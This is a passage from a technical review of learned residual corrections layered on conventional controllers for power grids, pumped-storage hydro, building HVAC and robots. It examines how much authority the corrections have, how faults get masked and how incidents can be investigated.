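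The correction authority adds up across rounds, so factors of 0.5 and 0.2 allow a total correction of 1.4 MVar on the example device. Factors of 0.6 and 0.3, the upper end of the recommendation, allow 1.8 MVar. A third round at 0.1 would bring the total to 2 MVar, enough for the networks together to cancel any command from the optimiser, even though each round adds less than the one before.

Stacking also complicates the test of switching the correction off. The second network's base is no longer readable because it includes a neural network. If an engineer switches off only the first network, the second receives inputs unlike those it trained on, so its output is little help in explaining the original failure. The software also clips the command after each round. Suppose the optimiser's command is 1.5 MVar, the first network adds 1 and the second subtracts 0.4. The software clips the first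 sum from 2.5 to 2, then the second network's correction reduces it to 1.6. Adding all three numbers and clipping once would give 2, so an investigator needs the intermediate command as well as the three numbers.

### How much a wrong base can explain

In the earlier example, the model's impedances are too low. The optimiser orders 0.17 MVar of absorption, the learned correction adds 0.5, and the voltage settles at 1.06, which is out of range. An engineer reruns the same moment without the correction and gets 1.075, which is worse. The test points to the base, but everyone already knew the base was wrong, and the correction was there to make up for it.

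An engineer can still find out exactly why the optimiser ordered 0.17 MVar, but that reason is based on a model whose lines differ from those of the real grid. The system stores what it has learned about the real lines in the network's weights. Using the same measurements to estimate the line impedances and correct the model would keep that knowledge readable. If the log of corrections shows the network repeatedly subtracting about half a megavar at one device, the model is probably wrong nearby.

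A learned correction is easier to check when engineers know what the base leaves out. *Residual Correction Models for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) starts from a standard simplification of the power flow equations that ignores reactive power and treats all voltages as nominal. A neural network then predicts the difference from the full solution. The text reports that this cut errors on a 118-bus system by roughly 35 to 45 percent, but the paper's own figures work out to 24 to 50 percent, depending on the neural network and the quantity predicted. This is a prediction task with no control loop, but an engineer still knows which physical effects the correction should contain and can check whether it looks plausible. If the base has unknown errors in its impedances, the engineer has no such expectation to check against.

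The 2022 work also assumes that the grid's layout stays fixed, so the network gets no information about which lines are in service. After a switching operation, the operator can update the optimiser's model, but the network would keep correcting for the old layout unless the design included a fallback for unfamiliar grid states.

### Corrections that outgrow the base

In the robotics paper *Policy Decorator*, Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024) add corrections to robot controllers that are themselves neural networks, trained to imitate demonstrations. They found that corrections with no size limit often became larger than the base controller's own actions and destroyed its behaviour. Early in training, random corrections also pushed the robot so far off course that it never succeeded and had nothing to learn from.

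Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to limit the correction and introduce it gradually, with the robot using it at a rising share of steps. The limits range from 0.03 for stacking cubes to 0.8 for one version of a pen-turning task. They choose a limit by starting near the typical size of the actions in the demonstrations and adjusting from there. On a grid where the optimiser usually orders 0.4 MVar, the same rule would suggest a limit of about 0.4 MVar, which is less than the 1 MVar that λ = 0.5 allows but still enough for the network to cancel a typical command.

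A limited correction can still decide most outcomes. In a peg-insertion task with 3 millimetres of clearance, one base controller succeeded 15 percent of the time, and adding a correction limited to 0.3 made it close to perfect. The team also found that only a few critical states need adjustment, which suggests that a limit wide enough for those states is wider than necessary everywhere else.

### Newer designs with simpler bases

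Recent grid work has moved towards bases that need no network model. Bouchkati, Sabirov and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Observable Residual Reinforcement Learning for PV-Inverter-Based Voltage Control in Distribution Grids*, object that an earlier residual method built on an optimiser needs measurements from every bus, which operators often don't have. Liu and colleagues' method needs them too. Bouchkati, Sabirov and colleagues use a droop rule as the base instead. As the voltage at an inverter rises, the inverter absorbs more reactive power, up to its maximum. If the voltage passes a further threshold, the inverter cuts the solar panels' output.

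An engineer can read this base command off a chart from a single voltage measurement, and no hidden impedance error can make that explanation false. This base is easier to trust but handles less of the control, because a droop rule can't coordinate inverters. The neural network does that, using measurements from all of them. The correction can also change how much solar power each inverter delivers, so a mistake could cost owners income as well as disturb the voltage. Because the method needs measurements only at the inverters, an investigator may have no record of the voltage anywhere else.

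*Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) applies the idea to a different grid problem, smoothing the rapid swings in a data centre's power demand. The base is a rule that sends slow changes to a battery and fast ones to a supercapacitor, a device that charges and discharges quickly but stores little energy. A neural network adds limited corrections to the commands for both devices. Together, the storage, the rule and the corrections cut the worst swing in generator frequency from 15.1 to 1.3 millihertz in simulations on a 140-bus system.

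You et al. clip each command to the device's power rating, much as the voltage controller does. They handle limits on stored energy with penalties during training and a safeguard that looks one step ahead at run time. A limit on the correction is weaker for storage than for an inverter, because errors accumulate. An extra 1 megawatt of discharge is a small correction at any instant, but after an hour it has removed a megawatt-hour from the battery. If the battery then runs out during a surge in demand, the log for that moment may show nothing unusual from the network, and the investigator would have to add up the network's corrections over the preceding hour.

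## Pumped-storage hydropower: keeping the contract with the base controller

A pumped-storage plant stores energy by pumping water from a lower to an upper reservoir, and recovers it by letting the water run back down through a turbine. In a conventional plant, the pump turns in step with the grid's frequency, so operators can't properly vary the power it draws. *Variable-Speed Operation of Hydropower Plants* (Valavi and Nysveen, 2018) reviews machines with a power converter, which lets the speed vary so that operators can adjust the pumping power, typically over a range of 30 to 40 percent.

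Kwon, Park and Kim (2026), in *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning*, add a learned correction to a simulated pump of this kind. They object that Liu and colleagues limited their correction on distribution grids to make learning easier, and that such a limit doesn't certify how the combined controller behaves. In their design, a conventional controller delivers the plant's contracted power, and the learned part may only adjust the pump's speed, within a range that the conventional controller "can always absorb". If that is right, the worst case doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so nobody needs to inspect the network to trust the plant to meet its contract.

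### One actuator for each controller

The contract specifies the average power over each five-minute block, so the plant can make up an early shortfall later in the block. If the pump draws 5.6 megawatts (MW) too little for the first 30 seconds of a 70 MW block, drawing 70.6 MW for the remaining 270 seconds brings the average back to 70 MW.

The base controller moves the guide vanes (adjustable blades around the pump), which Kwon and colleagues also call the gate. A feedforward term estimates the opening needed to meet the contract, and a proportional-integral term adjusts it based on performance so far in the block. The controller always gives the same command for the same inputs, which makes it easier to audit and certify.

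The learned policy sets the rotor speed:

$$\omega = 50 + 4\,\bar a, \qquad -1 \le \bar a \le 1$$

Here *ā* is the network's output, smoothed over a few seconds. Kwon and colleagues give speeds in hertz, with 50 as the rated speed, so the policy can command any speed from 46 to 54 Hz. The base controller always commands 50 Hz.

In the motor drives and on the distribution grids, the base and the residual shared an actuator, and an investigator had to split each command into two parts. Here the whole gate command comes from the conventional controller, and every departure from 50 Hz comes from the network. The two still affect each other through the water, because the flow depends on both:

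$$q = 120\, G\, \frac{\omega}{50}$$

where *q* is the flow in cubic metres per second and *G* the gate opening, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). A change in speed changes the flow and therefore the power, and the gate has to respond. As in the motor drives, an engineer therefore needs the residual's log to interpret the base controller's command.

The policy varies the speed because the most efficient speed depends on the contracted power *d*. In the simulation it is

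$$\omega_{\text{best}} = 50 - 3\,\frac{d-50}{20}$$

for contracts between 30 and 70 MW. It falls from 53 Hz at the light end to 47 at the heavy end, and a pump fixed at 50 Hz is right only at 50 MW. Away from the best speed, the pump wastes energy and suffers more vibration and cavitation, in which vapour bubbles form and collapse and erode the metal.

Kwon and colleagues combine these concerns in a degradation index, a weighted sum of the second-by-second change in power, the movement of the gate and the efficiency lost by operating away from the best point. Training rewards the policy for lowering the index as well as for keeping the contract.

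### Can the gate always make up for the speed?

The software keeps every speed command between 46 and 54 Hz, but whether the gate can absorb every speed in that range depends on the plant. Kwon and colleagues assert that it can but don't prove it. They don't derive the 4 Hz limit from the gate's capabilities or publish the gate controller's gains. They also don't test a policy that deliberately pushes the speed the wrong way, as Kim and colleagues did with an adversarial network on a robot arm. Applying the disturbance argument from motor drives would require both the gains and a worst case.

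Their published parameters allow a rough check. With the water lifted 100 metres, the simulated pump's power in megawatts is 0.981 times the flow times the efficiency. At 70 MW and the peak efficiency of 0.92, the flow is 77.6 cubic metres per second, which takes a gate opening of about 0.65 at 50 Hz and 0.70 at 46 Hz. The gate can move by at most 0.004 per second, so the adjustment takes about 14 seconds. Each block lasts 300 seconds and 0.30 of the opening is still unused, so the gate seems to have ample time and room to adjust.

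This sum ignores the delays in the plant. In the simulation, the gate, rotor and flow have time constants of 8, 20 and 30 seconds respectively, which is how long each takes to complete about two-thirds of a commanded change. A speed change near the end of a block may therefore leave too little time to correct the average.

The calculation also treats the pump as equally efficient at every speed. At 70 MW the best speed is 47 Hz, so a policy that orders 46 Hz is nearly right, and 54 Hz would be much worse. The table compares the calculations at 70 MW.

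| Pump model | Speed change | Gate opening | Time at the ramp limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak efficiency at every speed | 50 to 46 Hz | 0.65 to 0.70 | 14 s |
| Efficiency varies with speed and flow | 50 to 54 Hz | 0.68 to 0.88 | 48 s |
| The same, but power divided by efficiency | 50 to 54 Hz | 0.51 to 0.33 | 46 s |

In the second row the gate still has room to open, but much less. At 54 Hz it would be fully open at about 76 MW, or at 70 MW if the head (the height of the lift) fell to about 92.5 metres. The simulations never reach either point, because they hold the head at 100 metres and the contracts at 70 MW or less. *Scheduling of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kwon and Kim, 2026), a follow-up on selling a similar plant's power, lets the head range from 80 to 120 metres.

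The same three researchers changed the formula behind the third row between the two works. The first work multiplies by the efficiency to get the pump's power, and the follow-up divides by it. Division is right because a pump draws more electrical power than it puts into the water. With division, a badly chosen speed makes the pump draw too much power, so the gate has to close. The gate doesn't reach the end of its travel in this case, but at 54 Hz the plant draws its contracted 70 MW while lifting 31 percent less water than at 50 Hz.

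The meter used to settle the contract would show nothing wrong, so an operator would have to watch the flow or the efficiency to notice the network's mistake. This is fault masking with the roles reversed, since the trusted controller hides the network's mistake. It follows from the claim that the base can compensate for whatever the residual does.

### How much authority a real gate has

Speed has only a mild effect on power in the simulation. According to a rule of thumb in ABB Review (1996), a pump's power varies with the cube of its speed, so slowing from 50 to 46 Hz would cut power by 22 percent. In the simulated pump, the same change at a fixed gate opening cuts flow by 8 percent. Guide vanes can control a pump's flow only to a limited extent, according to the same article.

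That limitation affects the base controller too. Argonne National Laboratory's *Modeling Adjustable Speed Pumped Storage Hydro Units Employing Doubly-Fed Induction Machines* explains that fixed-speed units generally pump with the gate wide open and at a fixed load, because closing the gate increases the effort needed to lift the water. Kwon and colleagues write much the same in their introduction, yet they describe their base controller as current industrial practice for fixed-speed plants. That controller holds the speed at 50 Hz and uses only the gate to vary the power between 30 and 70 MW. Engineers can read this conventional controller, but they probably don't have much experience of relying on it for this job.

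Two Japanese plants, Yagisawa and Shiobara, offer a partial precedent. Argonne describes them as normally controlling their output with the guide vanes while the converter keeps the rotor at its optimal speed, but their vanes don't have to hold the power steady against a speed chosen independently of it. During a large disturbance, an extra signal also adjusts the converter and the gate together.

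Argonne also gives a reason to be wary of controlling speed with the converter and power with the gate. In a simulation it cites, a generating unit was ordered to reduce its power. The converter quickly brought the rotor to its new speed, but the power delivered to the grid rose at first and fell only after several seconds, which the researchers considered unacceptable. A five-minute average could hide such a swing, but the grid would still have to handle it.

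The energy stored in the spinning rotor causes part of the difficulty. Slowing the rotor releases energy, and speeding it up takes energy from the grid. The pump model of Kwon and colleagues leaves this out. Suppose the rotor holds 300 megajoules at 50 Hz. Slowing it to 46 Hz releases about 46 megajoules, or 0.15 MW averaged over a five-minute block. That is small next to 70 MW, but it is half the average block error they report for their controller in normal operation.

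The absorption argument also holds only if the gate works. If the gate jams at 0.65 during a 70 MW block and the policy orders 46 Hz, the simple model gives a shortfall of 5.6 MW, and the base controller can't move the gate to correct it. The residual can still shift the speed by up to 4 Hz, although that limit was justified by the base's ability to make such corrections. Kwon and colleagues do not simulate actuator or sensor failures. An operator who detected the jam could fix the speed at 50 Hz or switch to a different controller that uses speed to control the power.

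### Better efficiency, slightly worse tracking

The simulations use ten random seeds held out from training, and each covers one hour, or twelve blocks. In the normal scenario, the contracted power changes by up to 8 MW from one block to the next. In the stress scenario, it changes by up to 15 MW in a fixed pattern. The block error is the average gap between contracted and delivered power.

| Controller | Block error, normal (MW) | Index, normal | Block error, stress (MW) | Index, stress |
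|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone | 0.191 | 0.0134 | 1.164 | 0.0156 |
| Base with learned speed | 0.300 | 0.0036 | 1.179 | 0.0068 |
| Base with corrections trained on tracking alone | 0.218 | 0.0157 | 0.290 | 0.0188 |
| Model predictive control | 0.616 | 0.0060 | 1.295 | 0.0120 |

The learned speed cut the degradation index by 73 percent in the normal scenario and 56 percent under stress. The block error rose by about 0.11 MW in normal operation and hardly at all under stress. For a plant drawing around 50 MW, this looks like a good trade.

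Kwon and colleagues call the base controller's compliance with its contracts a hard guarantee, but they never state how large an error still counts as compliant. In the stress tests, the base controller alone missed its contracts by an average of 1.164 MW, six times its normal error and more than twice the 0.5 MW that training treats as negligible. The results support a more modest claim, that learned speed changes added little to the base's error.

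The model predictive controller sets the gate and the speed together, optimising for both tracking and degradation. Kwon and colleagues present it as a performance ceiling for a single-layer controller and conclude that combining the two aims forces a sacrifice. However, its horizon covers only 45 seconds of a 300-second block, and its options are limited to 17 gate openings and 9 speeds. A better optimiser might achieve both aims, and engineers could inspect its model.

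The reduction in the index comes entirely from efficiency. Without the efficiency part, the index reflects only changes in power and gate movement, and this remainder rose slightly with the learned speed in the normal scenario, from 0.0032 to 0.0035, and stayed at 0.0064 under stress. The index is a formula with chosen weights, and nobody has measured wear on a machine. The size of the reduction is uncertain even within the simulations. In a sensitivity test, the reduction relative to the base was only about 20 percent in normal operation and 40 to 48 percent under stress. Another test retrained the policy with slightly different weights and produced a normal index near 0.027, over seven times the main result. Kwon and colleagues don't explain the differences.

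### A formula that could replace the network

The policy kept the pump an average of 0.052 Hz from its best speed in the normal scenario, compared with 1.268 Hz for the base alone. The one-line formula above gives this target speed. The simulator uses the same formula to compute the pump's efficiency, and the policy receives the pump's distance from that target as an input. An engineer could program the drive to follow the formula directly, but Kwon and colleagues don't test this.

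A rough estimate suggests it would do as well. In the normal scenario, contracts change by about 4 MW on average, which moves the best speed by 0.6 Hz. A rotor with a time constant of 20 seconds that moves directly toward each new target would be off by about 0.04 Hz on average over the block. Argonne's model of such plants also sets speed and gate opening from relationships the manufacturer supplies.

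A network might be worth having if a real pump's best speed drifted away from the manufacturer's tables, for example as the pump wore. These simulations can't show whether it would help, because the simulated pump and the policy's input use the same formula. Engineers can still use the formula for diagnosis by plotting its output next to the policy's speed commands and looking for differences.

Falling back to the base controller also disturbs the plant unusually little in this design. Switching the correction off at 70 MW would return the speed from about 47 to 50 Hz, and the gate would have to move by at most about 0.07, which takes 17 seconds. The plant doesn't rely on the network to compensate for a large fault, so removing the network would mostly reduce efficiency.

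### Five percent of gate opening

The controller trained on tracking alone received no reward for efficiency or for sparing the machine. It could change the speed by up to 3 Hz and the gate opening by up to 0.05. Under stress, it cut the block error from 1.164 to 0.290 MW, according to the results table. The paper's text gives the reduced error as 0.215 MW and doesn't explain the difference.

An authority of 0.05 is equivalent to about 5.4 MW at 50 Hz and peak efficiency, several times the error the policy had to correct. The ramp limit applied to the combined gate command, so the policy couldn't move the gate faster than the base could. Presumably it opened or closed the gate further than the base would have, to correct the average before the block ended. Kwon and colleagues mention sharper behaviour near the ends of blocks and suggest that the reward for finishing on target may explain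 it.

The degradation index rose by about 17 percent over the base in normal operation and 21 percent under stress, yet the paper calls the stress result a "limited" improvement in the index. Efficiency hardly changed. The part of the index due to changes in power and gate movement rose by about 75 percent in normal operation and 55 percent under stress. A plant manager who watched only the contract would have seen the stress error fall by three-quarters and had no reason to check the gate for extra wear. A correction with little authority can thus have a large effect, some of which may be on a quantity that nobody is monitoring.

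The index doesn't count changes in speed, the only thing the proposed correction controls. Training penalises abrupt changes in the policy's output, but the reported index doesn't show any wear they cause. Valavi and Nysveen warn that varying the speed raises the risk of mechanical resonance, and that feeding a machine through a converter can add vibration and insulation problems.

The Compuerto plant in Spain shows how such trouble can arise, although no learned controller was involved. According to ABB Review, engineers rebuilt one of its generators for variable speed in 1993 and found the frame vibrating at twice the permitted level. The new rotor needed a smaller air gap, which strengthened magnetic forces close to the frame's natural frequency. The engineers ran the unit at 60 percent of its rated power that summer and later welded reinforcements to the frame. Vibration tests identified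 the cause, which records of power, speed and gate opening wouldn't have shown. For slow damage such as cavitation, an investigator might also need years of speed records to tell whether a learned correction had contributed.

### When the contract itself is the problem

Kwon and colleagues take each contract as given, but a plant's bids can commit it to power that no gate setting will deliver. In the follow-up by Park and colleagues, one learned policy bids for hourly contracts a day ahead, and another may depart from them by up to 10 MW during the day. The plant can't run steadily at very low power, and its permitted range shifts with the head. If it wins a contract for less than its minimum power, it has to stand idle, and the market charges or credits it for the difference.

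Small departures also add up in the reservoir. The storage should end each day at 25 percent, so a conventional controller takes over for at least the last hour, or up to six hours if the gap is large. The 10 MW limit doesn't apply to this controller, so it has more authority than the network it corrects. Without that advantage, a learned residual could push a plant further than its base controller could pull it back. In simulation, the storage ended at 24.96 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points.

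Park and colleagues compared two ways of preventing undeliverable contracts over 48 simulated days. The first only penalised them during training. The second restricted bids to what the plant could deliver and corrected any remaining undeliverable contracts before the market settled. With penalties alone, the median shortfall was equivalent to about 6 megawatt-hours a day. With the second method it was zero, and the plant earned $7,583 a day instead of $4,270. The penalty-only version appeared to trade better during the day, with an average income from that trading of $749 against $97. Park and colleagues attribute this to the market settling sales and purchases of power that the plant couldn't carry out.

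## Building heating and cooling: learned changes to the setpoint

In many building designs, the learned policy does not control an actuator directly, as it did in the pumped-storage design. It changes the temperature setpoint within a comfortable range, and the existing PID loop adjusts the valve or compressor. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues list this as one of four ways to use reinforcement learning in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026). The others are tuning the PID loop's constants, combining learning with model predictive control, and replacing the PID loop outright.

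In its simplest form, a setpoint residual adjusts a schedule that somebody chose:

$$T_{\text{set}} = T_{\text{schedule}} + \mathrm{clip}(r,\,-L,\,+L)$$

In the motor drives, an integral term gradually cancelled a constant correction added to the base controller's command. Here the correction changes the setpoint, so the integral term keeps adjusting the valve until the room reaches the new target. If *r* is −3 °C, the room ends up 3 degrees cooler. A strong base controller therefore gives no protection against a bad setpoint, and a well-tuned one follows it more exactly than a poorly tuned one would.

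The setpoint limit is at least easy to understand, because it is in degrees. The room stays in the chosen range as long as the equipment can keep up. On the distribution grids, an engineer needed the line impedances to convert a limit in megavars into a limit on voltage.

### Training on many simulated buildings

Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, want one controller that works in many buildings without retuning. At each step their policy adds an increment Δ to the current setpoint, and the software clips the result to a comfort range:

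$$T_{\text{set},t} = \mathrm{clip}(T_{\text{set},t-1} + \Delta_t,\ T_{\min},\ T_{\max})$$

A PID loop then runs the heat pump. Boitel and Zhang write that this arrangement improves safety and preserves interpretability, but they don't test whether anyone can interpret the results. An operator can read a setpoint of 18 °C, and the PID loop is as readable as before, but the reason for that setpoint is inside a neural network with memory, which may output different setpoints for identical readings depending on what came before.

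The increments also complicate the test of setting the correction to zero. This restores the schedule in the simple formula above, but with increments it leaves the setpoint where earlier steps put it. An investigator therefore needs a separate record of what the setpoint would have been without the policy.

Boitel and Zhang trained the policy by domain randomisation, which means giving it a different simulated building in each training episode. Twenty-five numbers describe each building, including its insulation, its heat pump and the constants of its PID loop. A second learned model proposes the buildings, and training steers it toward those with a high score:

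$$U(\xi) = J(\xi) - \lambda_1 C(\xi) - \lambda_2 \log p(\xi)$$

*ξ* is the set of 25 numbers, *J* is how well the policy currently performs in that building, and *p* is the current probability of proposing that building, so unusual buildings get a bonus. The term *C* penalises implausible heat pumps, buildings where a fixed setpoint gives poor comfort, and actuators that spend too long at their limits. This keeps training realistic, but it also means the policy trains less on buildings that the base controller heats poorly. A building with a failing heat pump would probably resemble these, so the policy is likely to have little training on equipment faults.

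All the tests were simulated. The table gives each controller's cost relative to a PID loop with a constant setpoint, calculated from the percentages that Boitel and Zhang report.

| Controller | Nominal zone | Zone with different dynamics | Three-zone building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant setpoint | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Policy trained on one zone | 27 | 82 | not tested |
| Policy trained on varied zones | 30 | 40 | 32 |
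| Model predictive control | not tested | 27 | 28 |

The cost counts discomfort and actuators at their limits as well as energy, so these aren't energy savings. A constant setpoint is also easy to beat because it doesn't adjust for changing electricity prices or empty rooms. The policy trained on one zone lost most of its advantage when the dynamics changed, but still did better than the constant setpoint. Boitel and Zhang take the smaller gap to predictive control in the three-zone building as a sign of robustness. However, the predictive controller may have been easier to match there because it controlled each zone separately, whereas in the single-zone case it had an exact model.

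### Two commercial buildings with Trane

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier field experiments by DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. The companies controlled the plants that chill water for cooling, first at a university and then at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

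Their system recommends setpoints rather than learning an additive correction. Every five minutes it chooses twelve values, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps to run. The plant's normal controller, a set of rules called the sequence of operations, contributes nothing to these values while the learned system is in control. Lower-level controllers on the equipment then track the setpoints. The permitted ranges are wide. Chilled water can be between about 4 and 11 °C, and between zero and three chillers can run, although hand-written rules chose the number of chillers during the experiments.

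The software generates up to 100,000 combinations that satisfy the fixed limits. Ten neural networks predict each one's energy use and its effect on 24 measurements that must stay within bounds. The software discards any combination that seems likely to break a bound, then usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. Control returns to the sequence of operations if no combination is left, if the system breaks a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or if the developers or Trane dislike what it is doing.

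The learned system and the normal controller ran the plant on alternate days for about three months at each site. Luo and colleagues dropped the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling load. Energy use fell by about 9 percent at the university and 13 percent at the complex. Savings were smaller on hot days with heavy loads, probably because machines near full capacity leave few settings to choose from. On the motor drives, by contrast, the relative bound gave the network its largest authority when the system was under the most strain.

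Early versions of the networks predicted energy use well but ignored the setpoints. The old rules had nearly always chosen the same setpoints, so the networks could predict without them, and the usual measure of accuracy didn't reveal the fault. The team found it by changing one value at a time, for example from two chillers to one, and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. These checks later became the main test for deploying a new version. The conventional controller, the sequence of operations, added nothing to the command but was still useful for diagnosis. The team regularly compared its choices with the learned system's and discovered several constraints that were too tight.

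Another behaviour that Luo and colleagues present as an improvement looks more like fault masking. The water in the main supply pipe was not supposed to exceed 45 °F. The sensor inside a chiller read 2 degrees higher than the one in the pipe, so when the chiller was set to 45, the pipe sensor measured 43. The policy learned to set the chiller to 47. This is fine if the chiller's sensor is wrong, but if the pipe sensor is wrong, the water is too warm even though the pipe reading is within the limit. The pipe reading alone would look normal, but a log of both readings would show the disagreement. Recalibrating a sensor could also make the learned offset wrong until the network learned a new one.

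### A valve controller retired before it moved a valve

A setpoint controller leaves the valve to a conventional loop. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe a system for hotel cooling units that learns the valve position itself. They call it a production system, but both generations of the controller have run only in shadow mode, which records recommendations without carrying them out. Their explanation for retiring the first generation is self-reported, and no failure in a building prompted the decision.

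The researchers had no physics simulator, so they built a substitute from the building's records. It predicted the effect of a valve position from the seven most similar moments in the log. But the old controller opened the chilled-water valve whenever a room got hot, so open valves and hot rooms often appeared together in the log. On some units the substitute reproduced this correlation and missed the cooling effect of opening the valve. In one test, valve opening and energy use moved in opposite directions on 26 of 45 units. An accident investigator could make the same mistake, because the log of any feedback loop mixes the controller's effects with the conditions it was responding to.

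Ali and colleagues patched the substitute, but different units needed different fixes. They say they also abandoned it because policies trained from scratch reached situations absent from the records, where the substitute was unreliable, and because it couldn't be used to tell whether a policy would work in the real building. It was also slow to start and needed new training for each site, and the finished policy couldn't adapt. The second generation learns directly from the recorded data every night.

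Neither generation is a residual controller. A PID suggestion is one of the network's 21 inputs, but its output need not depend on it. The software keeps each command within 10 percentage points of the last one executed. This limits how fast the valve moves but not how far, so it can still go from closed to fully open in ten steps. A residual limited to 10 points would always keep the command within 10 points of the base controller's. Training for the second generation also penalizes departures from the policy already in use. When the team replayed sixty days of data without this penalty and related terms, the commands drifted 49 to 90 points from the incumbent controller's.

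### A silent alarm

Suppose an office has a scheduled temperature of 21 °C, a learned policy that may set anything from 18 to 24, and an alarm that goes off when the room is more than 1 degree from its setpoint. At noon on a winter day, the policy starts lowering the setpoint by half a degree every half hour. The PID loop reduces the heating and the room follows, about half a degree behind. By three o'clock the room is at 18 °C and people are putting on their coats.

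The alarm has stayed silent because it measures only the gap between the room temperature and the setpoint. Lowering the setpoint by 3 degrees all at once would have set it off for a couple of hours while the room cooled, so lowering it in small steps makes this failure harder to notice. An engineer who examines the PID loop will find that every valve command was correct for the setpoint at the time, and the energy bill looks good too.

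The cause is in the records of how the policy chose the setpoint.

| What the records show | Probable source of the trouble |
|---|---|
| The occupancy sensor reports an empty room while carbon dioxide rises | The sensor |
| The inputs are correct and electricity is expensive | A reward that gives comfort too little weight |
| The inputs are correct and nothing is unusual | The network |
| The policy asked for 21 °C but the thermostat stayed at 18 | The connection to the thermostat |

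In the third case, engineers can rerun the network on the recorded inputs, changing one input at a time, as Luo and colleagues did. They need the exact version of the network and its stored memory, if it has one. In the fourth case, they need a record of what the thermostat accepted. A status label isn't enough, because in tests by Ali and colleagues, 78 of 104 units were reported as active while the software was withholding their commands.

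A second alarm could compare the room's temperature with the scheduled setpoint instead of the current one. In this office it would go off soon after one o'clock. But it would also go off whenever the policy lowered the setpoint to let an empty room cool down, and operators might learn to ignore it.

### Complaints in a house that was on target

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case in an occupied house in Indiana. For a month, a learning controller sent hourly setpoints to the thermostat, and the heat pump's own controls handled the rest. The occupants reported discomfort three times. In two of those cases, the setpoint and the room were both at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had said they wanted at that hour, so neither alarm would have gone off. If there was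 a fault, it may have been in the stated preference, and only a survey of the occupants revealed it.

The energy savings would also have been misleading without an adjustment for indoor temperature. Adjusted for outdoor temperature alone, the savings over a constant setpoint were 20.9 percent for the learning controller and 18.1 percent for a predictive controller. Part of these savings came from keeping the house cooler. When Mulayim and colleagues adjusted for indoor temperature as well, the savings were 8.0 percent for the learning controller and 11.3 percent for the predictive controller. The difference between the two controllers was not statistically significant in either comparison.

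This controller is much less opaque than Boitel and Zhang's because it learns a few cost weights and the parameters of a simple thermal model. The researchers could trace the low temperatures on a cold day to the weight on comfort. They could also see that the model had learned a negative area for solar heating, which would mean that sunshine cools the house. They could not clearly explain why the weight on the heat pump's power fell to zero.

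A fixed rule prevented any setpoint below 17 °C. According to Mulayim and colleagues, this ensured that the house never became dangerously cold, whatever the policy did. The rule does prevent the policy from causing dangerous cold, but the house could still get that cold if the heat pump failed or couldn't keep up.

### Time to find the cause

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that building temperatures change slowly enough to leave several minutes for computation between commands. People investigating a fault often have longer. The predictive controller's thermal model of the Indiana house implies a time constant of about four and a half hours. With the heating off and −11 °C outside, the house would take roughly an hour to cool from 20 to 18 °C. On a grid, by contrast, voltage responds almost as soon as an inverter changes its reactive power, and protective equipment may disconnect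 part of the network before anyone starts investigating.

The slow pace also lets an engineer test for the cause while the building is in use, by putting the thermostat back on its schedule for a day and seeing whether the complaints stop. Switching back usually causes little disruption, although a sudden rise of several degrees in the setpoint may turn on inefficient backup heating.

A setpoint that only wastes energy is harder to detect, because energy use also changes from day to day with weather and occupancy. Ali and colleagues calculate that, with their model of normal consumption, measuring a 10 percent saving to within half its size, at 68 percent confidence, would take about four weeks. A 5 percent saving would take about four months. Waste of the same size would presumably take as long to detect.

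## Robots with faults: corrections that act mainly when something is wrong

A walking robot with a weak motor may fall within about a second, whereas a house with its heating off may take an hour to cool by two degrees, which leaves time to look for the cause. Some designers therefore build residuals that do little in normal operation and act mainly after a fault. These designs are the strongest evidence that a small correction can decide what happens in an edge case, because they are built to do so.

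### A gate that opens when rewards fall

*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* starts with a policy that learned to move a healthy robot, and freezes it. The residual learns only while the robot is running, from the gap between the joints' actual motion and a recording of healthy motion. The total command is

$$a = a_{\text{base}} + g\,c\,G\,\Delta a$$

where Δ*a* is the learned correction, *G* a fixed gain of 0.35, *g* a gate between 0 and 1, and *c* a confidence term of at most 0.7. The gate depends on a running average of the reward. While this average stays close to its healthy value, the gate stays near zero and the robot does almost exactly what the frozen policy orders. If the reward stays low, the gate opens. Confidence builds up more slowly, and the correction needs both.

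For example, a learned correction of 0.1 for one joint would add about 0.0003 to the command with a gate of 0.02 and a confidence of 0.4. With the gate fully open and confidence at its maximum, it would add about 0.025, nearly 90 times as much. The software limits the correction to each joint to within 0.15, where a full command is 1, and drops any correction that, taken over all the joints, opposes the base.

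The team tested four simulated robots: a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, a four-legged Ant, a Humanoid and an arm that reaches for a point. Some faults reduced the motors to 40 to 90 percent of their strength or added a constant offset to their commands. Others made the body heavier, damped the joints or changed the friction with the ground. The controller received no notice of the faults. The table gives the average total reward over 30 runs, first for the frozen policy alone and then with the residual.

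| Robot | Weakened motors | Damped joints | Higher friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,612 → 7,239 | 5,093 → 7,502 | 11,958 → 19,517 |
| Ant | 4,542 → 5,622 | 3,816 → 4,728 | 3,796 → 4,551 |
| Humanoid | 8,168 → 13,981 | 10,108 → 15,282 | 11,099 → 19,825 |

The residual doubled HalfCheetah's reward when its motors were weak. On a healthy HalfCheetah, switching the residual on changed the average reward by less than 0.5 percent. Results varied a lot between runs, and the Humanoid's standard deviations with the residual were above 5,000. The abstract reports improvements of 66 percent for HalfCheetah and 53 percent for the Humanoid. The HalfCheetah figure matches the improvement in total reward over the three faults, but the same calculation for the Humanoid gives 67 percent.

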